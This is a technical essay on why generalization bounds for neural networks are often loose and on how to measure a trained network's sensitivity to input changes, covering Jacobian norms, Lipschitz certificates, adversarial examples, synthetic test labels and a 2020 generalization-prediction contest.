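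Photographs are not uniform noise, and if they lie near a low-dimensional surface, covering them takes far fewer cells. The number is still too large unless the dimension is very low. Bubeck and Sellke roughly guessed that the effective dimension of MNIST is between 15 and 150. A surface that extends one unit in each of 15 directions contains about 30 billion cells of side 0.2. Ma and Ying assume that the training inputs cover the distribution, on the grounds that real data often lie near low-dimensional surfaces, but they don't measure δ or ε.

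You can measure both on your own data without labels. First, you compute the distance from each of 10,000 held-out inputs to the nearest training input, after applying the network's preprocessing to both. You then choose a δ and calculate the fraction of held-out inputs whose distance exceeds it. By Hoeffding's inequality, ε is within 1.4 percentage points of that fraction with 95% confidence. If the held-out and training sets share near-duplicates, the coverage will look better than it is for new data.

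The slope K₂ of the target is harder to determine, because it depends on correct answers at inputs that nobody has labelled. The training set does give a lower limit. If labels are coded as 0 and 1, and r is the distance between the two closest training inputs with different labels, the target must have a slope of at least 1/r somewhere. Its term in the bound, 2K₂²δ², is then at least 2(δ/r)², so the bound can improve on always answering ½ only if δ is less than about a third of r. If even one training input is duplicated with the wrong label, r is zero and the bound is infinite.

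If this check succeeds, the next step is to bound K₁ throughout the neighbourhoods of the training inputs, which sampled Jacobians cannot do. Labelling the 10,000 held-out inputs and counting the network's errors would avoid both problems.

### A bump between two training inputs

Without a limit on the slope between the training inputs, smoothness at those inputs proves nothing about the function elsewhere. Consider the function

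b(x) = 16x²(1 − x)².

The function b(x) and its slope are both zero at x = 0 and x = 1, and b(½) = 1. We compare two one-parameter models, f(x; θ) = θx and g(x; θ) = θ·(x + 3b(x)), both trained on the inputs 0 and 1 with labels 0 and 1.

Because b is zero at both training inputs, the two models have the same training outputs for every θ, and therefore the same losses and gradients. Gradient descent from the same starting value then moves θ to 1 through the same sequence of values in both models. The trained models both interpolate the data, with the same training-loss Hessian and the same input derivatives at the training points. But at x = ½ the first model outputs 0.5 and the second outputs 3.5.

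The second derivative at x = 0 would reveal this particular bump. Replacing b with its fifth power keeps the bump's height the same, but the bump then has no effect on the first nine derivatives at that point. With other smooth functions in place of b, it has no effect on any derivative there.

Ordinary ReLU networks can contain bumps too. The unit

u(x) = ReLU( 1 − 8·ReLU(¼ − x) − 8·ReLU(x − ¾) )

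is inactive near 0 and near 1, and equals 1 between ¼ and ¾. Suppose that this unit and the two that feed it are part of a larger network, that those two feed nothing else, and that the training inputs are again 0 and 1. Since u is inactive at both, no gradient reaches its outgoing weight or any of the weights behind it. Two networks that start with outgoing weights of 0 and 10, and are otherwise identical, will have the same training outputs at every step, while their outputs at ½ always differ by 10. Weight decay would slowly shrink the difference, but the training examples never would. None of this shows that ordinary training produces such bumps, only that measurements at the training inputs cannot rule them out.

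This is consistent with a theorem that Litman and Guo (2026) prove in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*. If training is described as a continuous process with the squared loss, the change in a network's test outputs over any stretch of training is exactly a matrix A times the change in its training outputs. But A depends on how the weights affect the output at the test input. In the one-parameter example, moving the output at x = 1 by one unit moves the output at x = ½ by 0.5 in the first model and by 3.5 in the second. The theorem holds for both models and does not show which is closer to the truth.

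A bound on the slope across the whole gap would limit the bump's height. The steepest slope of b is about 3.1, so a bump of height a between training inputs a distance h apart has a maximum slope of about 3.1a/h. If the network's Lipschitz constant in the gap is at most K, the height is at most about Kh/3.1. This bound is useful only if h is small, which is the covering condition again.

### Kinks in the training process

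ReLU networks also violate some of these theories' smoothness assumptions about training. Litman and Guo require the outputs to have continuous second derivatives with respect to the weights, which fails wherever a ReLU unit switches on or off. Ma and Ying need only a finite C, but these kinks can make C very large. Suppose a hidden unit is barely inactive at a training input of length 1, and its outgoing weight is 1,000. The derivative of the output with respect to the unit's incoming weights is zero, but a tiny change in those weights can raise it to 1,000. If the other derivatives are small, C must be nearly 1,000, and the error bound contains C².

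Other bounds rely on algorithmic stability, meaning that replacing one training example changes the trained network only slightly. Litman and Guo point out that these bounds require global Lipschitz constants, which are unavailable for neural network losses. The usual proofs for SGD also assume that the gradient changes gradually with the weights.

When the loss is not smooth, one gradient step can move two nearly identical models far apart. Consider two copies of the model ReLU(ax), one starting at a = 0.000001 and the other at a = −0.000001. Both are trained on the input 1 with the label 1, the loss ½(ReLU(ax) − 1)² and a step size of 0.1. The first copy is active, so one gradient step moves it to about 0.1. The second is inactive and has zero gradient, so it doesn't move. The distance between them grows by a factor of about 50,000. If the loss were smooth and its curvature never exceeded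 1, the factor could be at most 1.1.

### An argument against uniform convergence

Uniform convergence, an alternative to covering, limits the gap between training and test error for a whole class of functions at once. One can narrow the class to the functions that the training algorithm actually produces from typical datasets. Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter showed in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) that even then the bound can be too loose to be useful.

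The numbers in this example are invented. Each label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input coordinate is 7y, and the other 100,000 coordinates are independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. A linear classifier starts with all its weights at zero and takes one gradient step on 1,000 examples. Its weights are then proportional to the sum of label times input over those examples.

On a fresh example, the first coordinate contributes 1,000 × 49 = 49,000 to the score of the correct label. The noise contribution has a standard deviation of about √(1,000 × 100,000) = 10,000. An error requires the noise to be at least 4.9 standard deviations in the wrong direction, which happens less than once in a million examples.

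Reversing the sign of every noise coordinate in the training set gives a dataset exactly as probable as the original, because Gaussian noise is symmetric. The classifier's weights contain the noise of each original example, so the noise in each reversed example subtracts about 100,000 from the score of its correct label. The typical score is then 49,000 − 100,000 = −51,000, and the classifier misclassifies essentially all 1,000 reversed examples.

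The classifier therefore has a true error of almost 0% and a measured error of 100% on a typical dataset. Every class that includes the classifiers learned from typical datasets has this problem, so a uniform-convergence bound must allow for a gap of nearly 1 between true and measured error, even though the gap is close to zero when a classifier is measured on its own training set.

This rules out a method of proof, and only for bounds that limit the difference between true and measured error in both directions. The measured error in the example is too high, so a bound that only limits how far the true error can exceed the measured error remains possible. According to *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023), Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem covers linear classifiers, Gaussian data and a specific form of SGD. The theorem itself does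 not establish the result for deep networks.

### What the network and its training set leave undetermined

Gastpar and colleagues prove a broader result, which applies however a bound is proved. They consider estimates of true error computed from the training set, the trained network and the class of functions the architecture can represent. Such an estimate is uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every data distribution. They show that no estimate of this kind is uniformly tight when the class of functions is rich enough compared with the training set.

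Suppose there are 100,000 equally likely images, and the architecture can give them any combination of two labels. Someone trains a network on 50,000 examples drawn from these images, and it fits them all. The training algorithm may have been biased towards exactly the right labelling, so that the network's error is 0. Or it may have fitted the training labels and labelled the rest at random. At least half the images are unseen, and the network gets about half of those wrong, so its error is at least about 25%. The network and the training set can be identical in the two cases. Any error estimate computed from them would then be the same in both, so it must be wrong by at least about 12.5 percentage points in one of them.

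The general theorem uses the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. If the training set has at most half that many examples, no estimate can be reliably within about 1/8 of the true error. If an estimate is accurate at least half the time for networks with zero error, it must be inaccurate for roughly half of the combinations of labelling and fitting algorithm.

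The theorem covers smoothness measures because it allows the estimate to depend on everything about the trained network, including its exact Lipschitz constant and its Jacobian at every unseen image. The two cases in the example differ only in the correct labels of the unseen images, which cannot be inferred from any property of the network.

A second theorem by Gastpar and colleagues covers estimates that can use a full description of the training algorithm. It shows a trade-off in which an algorithm that learns one part of a rich class well cannot have a tight error estimate across all distributions. In their example, the 11 labels are the possible remainders after division by 11, and the correct label is a weighted sum of the inputs, reduced to its remainder. Any two different rules of this kind disagree on 10/11 of the inputs. When there are fewer examples than unknown weights, several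 rules fit the data, and an algorithm with a suitable built-in preference picks one. If the true rule matches the preference, the error can be 0, and otherwise it is typically about 91%. No estimate can be within 45 percentage points of the true error more than about 60% of the time, compared with half the time for a coin flip between 0 and 91%.

These theorems do not rule out bounds that are valid but loose, or bounds that are tight for a particular algorithm and a restricted set of distributions. They also do not rule out measuring error on held-out data, since a validation set provides the labels that the estimate lacks. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a bound state its assumptions about the distribution or the algorithm, and they acknowledge disagreement over which published bounds their theorems cover.

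### Non-vacuous bounds for ImageNet networks

Than and colleagues report error bounds below 100% for 20 large image networks, without modifying the networks. This is the best counterexample to the claim that local behaviour cannot give useful error bounds.

They start from a weakness in the earlier robustness bounds, which use the largest variation in loss, v, within any cell that contains a training example. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, a single such cell with both right and wrong answers makes v equal to 1 and the bound vacuous. Suppose two labels are equally likely for 1% of inputs. The best possible classifier errs on 0.5% of all inputs, but once a training example falls among the ambiguous ones, v is 1, and more data will not reduce it.

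Than and colleagues therefore average over the cells. Let nᵢ be the number of training examples in cell i, eᵢ the average difference in loss between a training example and a fresh example in that cell, and aᵢ the network's true error rate there. They prove two bounds of particular interest:

true error ≤ training error + Σᵢ (nᵢ/n)·eᵢ + sampling term,

true error ≤ Σᵢ (nᵢ/n)·aᵢ + sampling term.

The networks came from the PyTorch library and were trained on 1,281,167 ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. The researchers formed 10,000 cells around randomly chosen images from the 50,000-image validation set, then used the whole set to estimate eᵢ and aᵢ. The table shows six of the 20 networks. All values are in percent and at 99% confidence. For comparison, the third column is the error rate that PyTorch reports for the validation set plus the Hoeffding margin for 50,000 images, 0.73 percentage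 points.

| Network | Validation error | Counting errors | Bound from local error rates | Bound from average variation | Bound from largest variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 V1 | 30.2 | 31.0 | 62.5 | 91.7 | 152.7 |
| VGG19 | 27.6 | 28.4 | 59.1 | 82.1 | 147.0 |
| ResNet50 V1 | 23.9 | 24.6 | 54.6 | 74.3 | 143.1 |
| DenseNet161 | 22.9 | 23.6 | 51.8 | 68.1 | 140.0 |
| ResNet152 V2 | 17.7 | 18.4 | 46.8 | 55.2 | 133.7 |
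| SwinTransformer B V2 | 15.9 | 16.6 | 44.4 | 55.1 | 134.5 |

Across all 20 networks, the bound from local error rates ranged from 44.4% to 62.5%, and the bound from average variation from 55.1% to 91.7%. Both bounds are non-vacuous, but they use the validation labels, and counting errors with those labels gives a much stronger result. For ResNet18, the weighted average of the local error rates is 31.0%, close to the validation error of 30.2%, as expected from an average of error rates on the same images. The sampling term adds 31.5 points.

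Than and colleagues prove that the main term of the bound from local error rates is never larger than that of the bound from average variation. The bound from local error rates doesn't use the network's variation at all, so smoothness doesn't help tighten the bound here either.

They also report a correlation of −0.993 between accuracy and the bound from local error rates, which is unsurprising because that bound is built from validation errors. Even the vacuous bound from the largest variation has a correlation of −0.967 with accuracy. With v equal to 1, this bound is essentially the training error plus 100 points and a sampling term, and the networks with lower training error tend to be more accurate.

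The computed values aren't strictly guarantees, because the theorems require the true eᵢ and aᵢ and the calculation uses estimates. These estimates are rough, since each cell has only five validation images on average. Than and colleagues describe the non-vacuousness as "only empirical".

In a later paper, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, Than and Phan (2025) give a bound that can be calculated from the training set, and claim that it needs no validation labels. They apply it to 30 ImageNet networks with up to 645 million parameters. The bound is the training error plus a term that depends on how the training examples are distributed among 200 cells. For ResNet50 V1, with the cells that gave the tightest results, the bound is 13.1% + 26.5% = 39.6%, compared with a test error of 23.9%.

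The added term does not depend on the network, and this leads to a contradiction. If a network memorizes the ImageNet photographs with random labels, its training error is 0, and the added term is still 26.5 points because the cells depend only on the images. The bound would then guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the network is wrong on at most 26.5% of fresh examples. But when labels are drawn at random from 1,000 classes, every network is wrong on 99.9% of fresh examples.

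The theorem cannot be correct as stated, because it assumes only independent examples and a bounded loss, and explicitly allows the network to depend on the training set. The proof outline may neglect this dependence when it holds the network fixed while averaging over training sets. If the network had been fixed before anyone drew the 1.28 million images, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of about 0.12 percentage points.

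## How to measure sensitivity around real inputs

Even without a usable error bound, one can measure how a trained network responds to small changes in real inputs. Most of these measurements need no labels and little computation. But the result depends on which inputs one tests, which output one records, the kind and size of the change, and how one summarizes the values. Two people who choose differently can rank the same networks in opposite orders.

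### Choosing what to measure

Held-out inputs are the natural choice for measuring sensitivity on new data, because training has directly shaped the network's outputs on the training inputs. *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017) compared training and test images on convolutional networks, using the size of the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This size tracked the generalization gap in every setting when measured on test images, but failed to do so for two of the networks, VGGNet and NIN, when measured on training images.

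Part of that success follows from the definition. With cross-entropy, the input gradient of the loss is the transposed Jacobian of the class scores times the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct label. That difference is almost zero for a training example that the network fits with near certainty, and its length is about √2 for a confident mistake. The average over test images therefore tends to grow with the number of mistakes. Computing this average also requires the test labels.

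A perturbation test can record either the class scores before the softmax, called logits, or the probabilities after it. Logits have no natural scale, and probabilities hardly change when one class already has a probability near 1.

The size of the perturbation matters because a derivative describes only infinitesimal changes. The function f(x) = x + 0.001·sin(10,000x) has a slope of 11 at 0 and slopes as low as −9 elsewhere. But moving from 0 to 0.1 changes the output by between 0.099 and 0.101, an average slope of about 1. A test with steps of 0.1 misses the sine term's ripple, while the derivative at a single point mostly reflects it. If the application involves changes of a certain size, such as camera noise, the test should use perturbations of that size.

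The size also needs a unit, because image networks commonly receive rescaled pixel values. If the rescaling divides pixel values by 0.3081, as is usual for MNIST, a slope of 32.9 per rescaled unit is a slope of 107 per unit of the original brightness. Comparing networks that rescale their inputs differently requires first converting the slopes to a common unit.

An average can hide a few extreme inputs. If 99 inputs have a Jacobian norm of 1 and one has a norm of 1,000, the mean is about 11 and the median is 1. Reporting the median, a high percentile and the maximum avoids this. The maximum usually rises with more inputs, so it is comparable only between samples of the same size.

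### Estimating the norm of the Jacobian

The Jacobian J has one row per output and one column per input coordinate. Its Frobenius norm, ‖J‖_F, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries and measures average sensitivity. If each input coordinate receives independent Gaussian noise of small variance σ², the expected squared change in the output is about σ²‖J‖_F².

One backward pass through the network gives one row of J, so an exact calculation for ten classes takes ten passes. For 1,000 classes it takes 1,000, which is expensive over a large test set. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, analyse a cheaper estimate:

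1. Draw a random vector v of length 1 with one coordinate for each of the C outputs.
2. Compute the gradient of v·f(x) with respect to x in a single backward pass. This gradient is vᵀJ.
3. Multiply its squared length by C.
4. Average the result over several draws of v.

The average converges to the squared norm, because

‖J‖_F² = C · E‖vᵀJ‖².

The paper's formula for the sample average omits the factor C, the number of classes, although its algorithm includes it. With ten classes, leaving it out makes the estimated norm too small by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

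The estimate of the squared norm from a single draw is least accurate when the Jacobian has rank one, meaning its rows are all multiples of one vector. With 1,000 classes, the estimate's standard deviation is then 141% of the true value, and 100 draws reduce this to 14%. For the mean squared norm over 10,000 inputs with similar norms, one draw per input gives an error of about 1.4%. Taking the square root for each input before averaging can make the average norm up to 20% too low.

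Another estimate uses only the network's outputs, so it works for a model that can be queried but not differentiated. The method, described in *Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning* (2024), repeatedly adds Gaussian noise with a small standard deviation σ to the input, averages the squared change in the output, and divides by σ². About 200 draws reduce the error in the squared norm to 10% or less. The estimate includes the function's curvature if σ is too large, and rounding error dominates if σ is too small. For example, 32-bit arithmetic stores a score near 10 to within about a millionth, so a change of 0.00001 is uncertain by roughly 10%. At a suitable σ, halving it should leave the estimate almost unchanged.

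### Sampled and certified slopes

The local Lipschitz constant K is the largest spectral norm of J in a region. The Frobenius norm of J is at least as large as its spectral norm, and with ten outputs it can be up to √10 times as large, so it can exceed K. One can estimate the spectral norm at one input by starting with a random direction v, computing Jᵀ(Jv), rescaling the result to length 1, and repeating with the result as the new v. The length of Jv then approaches the spectral norm.

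Sampled points give only a lower bound on K, and an optimizer that searches for the steepest point usually gives a higher one. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) use such a search in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* to check formulas for common activation functions. They find that the constant is ½ for the softmax and ¼ for the sigmoid, where earlier publications had given 1 for both. Khromov and Singh used a simpler method to test points outside the data. They found the 1,000 ImageNet photographs at which a pretrained ResNet-18 had the largest Jacobian norms, then measured the norm at the average of every pair.

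A certified bound has to hold at every point of the region, including those nobody has tested. The simplest one multiplies the spectral norms of all the layers. A small example shows how loose this can be:

f(x) = 100·ReLU(x) − 99·ReLU(x).

A network with first-layer weights (1, 1) and second-layer weights (100, −99) computes 100 ReLU(x) − 99 ReLU(x) = ReLU(x), so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The product of the layers' norms is 199 because it doesn't account for the two terms largely cancelling.

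Restricting the region can tighten the bound. Over the interval from 0.5 to 1.5, both hidden units receive only positive inputs, so each has slope 1 and the certified slope of f is exactly 100 − 99 = 1. From −1.5 to −0.5, both units are inactive and the certified slope is 0. Over an interval that contains 0 in its interior, each unit's slope can be anything from 0 to 1. If the calculation treats the two slopes as independent, it has to allow for a slope of 1 in the first unit and 0 in the second, which gives a bound of 100.

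Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, apply the same idea layer by layer in deep networks. For a ball around an input, the method bounds the range of every hidden unit, uses that range to limit the unit's slope, and passes the next layer a matrix that summarizes the earlier ones. They tested it on a network with 5 inputs and 30 layers of 128 units. The product of the layer norms gave an upper bound on sensitivity of 3.07 × 10¹⁰, while the Jacobian norm at the centre of the ball gave a lower bound of 0.0015, thirteen orders of magnitude smaller. As the ball shrank, the method's certified upper bound fell sharply and approached 0.0015.

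They also trained two small networks on MNIST, one of them with a penalty on the Jacobian. For each input, a bound guarantees a radius within which the predicted class cannot change. The mean radius was 6.14 times as large with certified local bounds as with the product bound of 236.4. For a margin of 10 between the top two scores (an invented figure), the product bound certifies a radius of 0.03, and 6.14 times that is 0.18. Both are still small compared with changing one pixel from black to white, which moves the image by 1 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

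For larger networks, certified bounds are often too loose to use. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) compares the product bound with sampled local estimates and finds the bound impractically loose for ResNet-110, a 110-layer image network. Another option is to enforce a small bound during training. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) did so for a transformer with 145 million parameters. With a certified bound below 10, the model reached 21% validation accuracy on internet text. Matching an ordinary baseline's 39.4% accuracy raised the certified bound to 10²⁶⁴, though the true Lipschitz constant may be far lower.

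A useful report gives both the sampled value and the certified value, along with the region to which they apply. If the two values are 4 and 5, K is nearly known. If they are 4 and 4 billion, the sampled value may still help to compare networks, but it can't support a guarantee.

### The 2018 study of fully connected networks

The best-known evidence that sensitivity tracks generalization comes from Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*. For fully connected image classifiers, they measured the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the output probabilities, averaged over test images. They also counted how often hidden units switched between their linear pieces (on and off, for a ReLU) as an image was shifted sideways, which indicates how many linear regions the path crosses.

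Their first experiment compared behaviour near the training data with behaviour elsewhere. They trained a 20-layer ReLU network on MNIST 128 times and measured it along ellipses in the input space. Some ellipses were random, with points that had about the same norm as real inputs but lay far from them. Others passed through three training images, either of the same digit or of different digits. The Jacobian norm stayed uniform along the random ellipses. Along the ellipses through training images, it dropped sharply near each image and rose in between, especially when the three digits differed. The switching rate behaved the same way. Measuring only on random noise would therefore not have shown the low sensitivity near the data.

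The second experiment used pairs of CIFAR-10 networks that differed in one setting:

- true or random training labels;
- training with or without shifted and mirrored copies of the images;
- ReLU or HardSigmoid activations (the latter level off at 0 and 1);
- small random batches or the full training set at every step.

In each comparison, the choice that gave the smaller generalization gap also gave the smaller Jacobian norm. That choice also gave the lower switching count in every comparison except the batch test. Both networks in a pair had to fit the training set perfectly, except in the augmentation test, where few networks trained on altered images did. The batch test also changed the optimizer, because the full-batch networks used L-BFGS.

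For the third experiment, Novak and colleagues trained 335,671 networks with randomly chosen settings. Widths ranged from 1 to 65,536 units and depths from 2 to 65 layers, with five activation functions and five optimizers. Of these, 2,160 reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 2,097 reached at least 99.9% on CIFAR-100. Networks with smaller Jacobian norms tended to have smaller generalization gaps on both datasets, and a smaller experiment gave similar results. The paper shows this relation in scatter plots without a correlation coefficient, so we can't compare its strength with the scores of the flatness measures.

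The switching count failed in comparisons between networks of different sizes, because larger networks have more units to switch. Replacing one ReLU unit with ten identical copies, each with a tenth of the outgoing weight, leaves the network's function and Jacobian unchanged but multiplies that unit's contribution to the count by ten.

Network size may also explain some of the Jacobian norm's success, as it may in the double-descent experiments. The network with the smallest gap had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest network that could fit the data. The paired tests are better evidence on this point because both networks in each pair were the same size.

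### Evidence from other architectures

Novak and colleagues left convolutional networks and other tasks to future work. They also warned against extending the result to problems such as weather forecasting, where a small change in the input may correctly change the answer. *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) did part of this work and proposed sensitivity to random input noise as a practical proxy for generalization in many settings. It reports that dropout and batch normalization lower this sensitivity in the same way they lower test loss.

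Deliberately reducing the Jacobian norm gives a less favourable result. Hoffman and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on all of MNIST with several forms of regularization and measured the Jacobian of the logits.

| Regularization | Test accuracy | Jacobian norm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 32.9 |
| Dropout | 98.6% | 21.5 |
| Weight decay | 99.2% | 4.6 |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0% | 1.1 |
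| All three | 99.1% | 1.2 |

The penalty made the norm 30 times smaller without changing accuracy. MNIST leaves little room for improvement, but the result was similar with only ten training images per class, where accuracy was 83.3% without the penalty and 84.5% with it, a difference within the reported uncertainty. The penalty did make the networks more resistant to noise and deliberate attacks, so a lower norm can be useful even when it doesn't indicate a lower average error.

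No one seems to have directly repeated the 2018 study with transformers or current image networks. Recent papers more often examine the directions in which a network is sensitive. Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, call a classifier normal-aligned if, at each training input x, a small change affects the output only through its component along x. They trained a one-layer transformer on modular arithmetic and found that a weaker form of this alignment rose along with test accuracy. In an experiment on part of MNIST, more data augmentation led to less alignment. Augmentation usually improves image classifiers, so high alignment is not in general a sign of a better network.

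*Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) counts the independent directions to which an image encoder responds strongly. Its hypothesis is that an encoder needs many such directions to represent which properties belong to which object, so insensitivity in too many directions would be a defect.

### Confident errors look insensitive

The Jacobian of the probabilities can be tiny at an input that the network gets badly wrong. Take a linear classifier with two classes and weight vectors w₁ and w₂, and let p be the probability of the first class. Moving the input changes p at a rate of p(1 − p)·(w₁ − w₂) and changes the other probability by the opposite amount, so

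‖J‖_F = √2 · p(1 − p) · ‖w₁ − w₂‖.

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.000999 at p = 0.999, so the norm is 250 times smaller at the confident prediction. The formula doesn't depend on which class is correct.

Novak and colleagues found that some test images their networks misclassified had Jacobian norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified images. The images with the very largest norms were mostly misclassified, so a high norm is a reasonable warning sign of an error, though a low one doesn't rule an error out.

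The same effect complicates the correlation across networks. A network that has fitted its training data is typically less certain on the test images it gets wrong, which raises p(1 − p) there. The average Jacobian norm may therefore rise with the error rate only because confidence falls, even if the logits of all the networks are equally steep. Consistent with this, Novak and colleagues found the Jacobian of the logits less predictive of test performance than the Jacobian of the probabilities. A simple control is to compute the average of 1 − Σp_k² on the same inputs, where p_k is the probability of class k. If this average ranks the networks by test performance as well as the Jacobian norm does, measuring the Jacobian has not improved the ranking.

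Using logits instead of probabilities avoids the effect of saturation, but the measured sensitivity still depends on the logits' scale. Suppose a classifier's two logits differ by 4. Doubling both logits doubles their Jacobian and makes the Jacobian of the probabilities 26 times smaller, yet no prediction changes. Dividing the difference between the top two logits by the norm of that difference's gradient with respect to the input avoids both problems. This ratio doesn't change when the logits are rescaled, and it estimates the distance to the point where the two classes tie, though only by extrapolating from the slope at one point.

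The output that is better for measuring sensitivity is not necessarily better to use in training. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) found that penalizing the Jacobian of the logits helped somewhat more than penalizing the Jacobian of the probabilities, in a test with 2,000 MNIST training images. This is possibly because a network can reduce the penalty on the probabilities just by becoming more confident.

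### Typical and worst directions

The Frobenius norm describes the effect of random perturbations, which in high dimensions typically change the output much less than the worst perturbation of the same length. For a linear function w·x of 784 pixels, the perturbation of length r that changes the output most points along w and changes it by ‖w‖r. A random perturbation of the same length has a typical (root-mean-square) effect of ‖w‖r/√784, so the worst perturbation has 28 times the effect. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, the factor is 388.

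With several outputs, the factor between the worst direction's effect and the typical effect depends on how many directions have a substantial effect. Walker and colleagues define the Jacobian's effective rank, s, as ‖J‖_F² divided by the squared spectral norm. The factor is then √(784/s). With ten outputs, s lies between 1 and 10, so the factor lies between 8.9 and 28. Measuring both norms gives the factor for a particular network and input.

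This is how a network can be stable under noise and still have adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first reported them in deep networks. They used an optimizer to look for the smallest change that would make the network assign a chosen wrong class, while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. For every image they tried, they found such a change, and it was usually too small to notice.

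One MNIST network in "Intriguing properties of neural networks" had two hidden layers of 100 units and a test error of 1.64%. Adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (root mean square) made it misclassify every training image. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel is a larger change, but it caused no errors on the same images.

The linear calculation accounts for this. A change of 0.058 per pixel has a length of 0.058 × 28 = 1.62. If the score margin vanishes at that distance in the worst direction, noise of 0.1 per pixel has to deviate by 16 standard deviations in that direction to have the same effect. Noise of 0.3 per pixel still has to deviate by 5.4 standard deviations, which should almost never happen, yet the network misclassified 5% of the images. Some images probably lie much closer to a boundary than average, and the network is not linear over such long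 distances.

Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples as occupying low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image will not find efficiently. Some of these examples also fool other networks. Of the images altered to fool a network with hidden layers of 200 units, 20.3% also fooled one with layers of 100. Since such inputs seldom arise by chance, a network can be vulnerable to them and still have a low average error. A system that people have a reason to attack therefore needs a separate test for them.

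A successful attack at distance r proves that the nearest input with a different predicted class is at most r away, while a certified radius gives a lower bound on that distance. A failed attack proves neither bound, because a better optimizer might have succeeded.

### What a run without failures establishes

Suppose a tester adds random noise to an image 3,000 times and the predicted class never changes. If such noise changes the class with probability q, the probability of seeing no changes in 3,000 trials is (1 − q)^3000, which is 5% when q is 0.1%. The tester can therefore rule out values of q above about 0.1% with 95% confidence.

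The bound applies only to that image and that way of drawing the noise. In the linear example with a margin of 16 standard deviations, random noise would cause a failure less than once in 10⁵⁸ trials, so running more trials would not help, although an optimizer could find a failure at a shorter distance. The earlier 3,000 trials used independent noise in each pixel, so they are not evidence about blur or a shift in brightness, which would need a new test.

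The bound also depends on how the trials are spread over images. With one perturbation of each of 3,000 independently drawn images, the 0.1% bound applies to the average failure rate over the distribution of images. Testing 100 perturbations of each of 30 images gives the same total, but failures may be concentrated in a few kinds of image. If fragile images fail nearly every time and the others never do, the run amounts to 30 independent trials, and up to 9.5% of images could still be fragile.

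## How to test a network on synthetic inputs

Testing a network on thousands of noisy copies of an image can show that the predicted class is stable, but not that it is correct. To count the network's errors on synthetic inputs, the tester needs a correct label for each input.

### Where the labels come from

The source of the label depends on how the tester makes the input.

| Synthetic input | Source of the label | How the label can be wrong |
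|---|---|---|
| Altered real example | The original example | The alteration changes the answer or removes the object |
| Mixture of training examples | One or both of the examples | The mixture belongs to another class, or to none |
| Simulated input | The settings that produced the scene | The object is hidden, or the simulator's rules are unrealistic |
| Sample from a generative model | The class given to the model | The model produced something else |

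Whether an alteration preserves the label depends on the task. Turning an image upside down doesn't change the label of a cat photograph, but it turns a 6 into a 9. In *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves* (2021), Schiff, Quanz and colleagues therefore rotated CIFAR-10 photographs by up to 180° either way, but house numbers by at most 90°. They also shifted images by up to half their width, which can push much of a digit out of the frame.

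Mixing two images means averaging their pixel values, with weight 1 − α on one and α on the other. If both images belong to the same class, testers usually keep that class as the label, but this label may be wrong. Suppose one class lies on a circle of radius 1 and the other on a circle of radius 2 around the same centre. Two points on the outer circle that are 120° apart have their midpoint on the inner circle, where the correct label is the other class. If the images belong to different classes, the label comes from the image with more weight, so a blend of 51% cat and 49% dog counts as a cat.

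A driving simulator may label a frame "pedestrian" because the scene contains one, even if a parked van completely hides the person. A generative model given the class "cat" may produce an image that looks more like a dog.

If 2% of the labels are wrong, the measured accuracy can be up to two percentage points too high or too low. You can estimate the rate of wrong labels by asking people to label a random sample of the synthetic inputs without showing them the assigned labels. If they confirm all 300 labels in a sample, the rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. Inputs on which the labellers disagree with each other may have no clear answer, so it is best to report them separately.

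### The 2020 competition

Much of the evidence on synthetic tests comes from a public contest called Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning, which Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020) describe in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*. Contestants wrote a program that took a trained network and its training data and returned a single number, meant to be larger for networks with a larger generalization gap. The program had about five minutes per network and no access to test data.

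The contest used 550 image classifiers, divided into eight tasks. Each task had one dataset, one type of architecture and a range of settings such as depth, batch size and dropout. Contestants could download Tasks 1 and 2 and see their scores on Tasks 4 and 5 during the contest. Tasks 6 to 9 were private and decided the winner. (There was no Task 3.)

As in the 2019 study of 2,187 networks, the organizers trained every network to about the same fit, here nearly 100% training accuracy or a fixed cross-entropy. Two networks with the same architecture and perfect training accuracy could still differ by as much as 20 percentage points in test accuracy.

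The contest ranked entries by conditional mutual information, which works as follows:

1. For every pair of networks in a task, record which has the larger gap and which has the larger value of the measure.
2. Choose some training settings, such as depth and learning rate, and keep only pairs that agree on them.
3. Calculate how much of the uncertainty about which network has the larger gap disappears once the measure's order is known.
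4. Repeat this for other choices of settings, including none at all, and keep the lowest result.

In symbols, the score for a task is

J = min over S of I(V_g ; V_μ | S) / H(V_g | S),

where V_g is the order of the two gaps, V_μ is the order given by the measure, S is the chosen set of settings, I is mutual information and H is entropy. Published scores multiply J by 100. A measure that reflects nothing but depth gets zero, because it cannot separate networks of the same depth.

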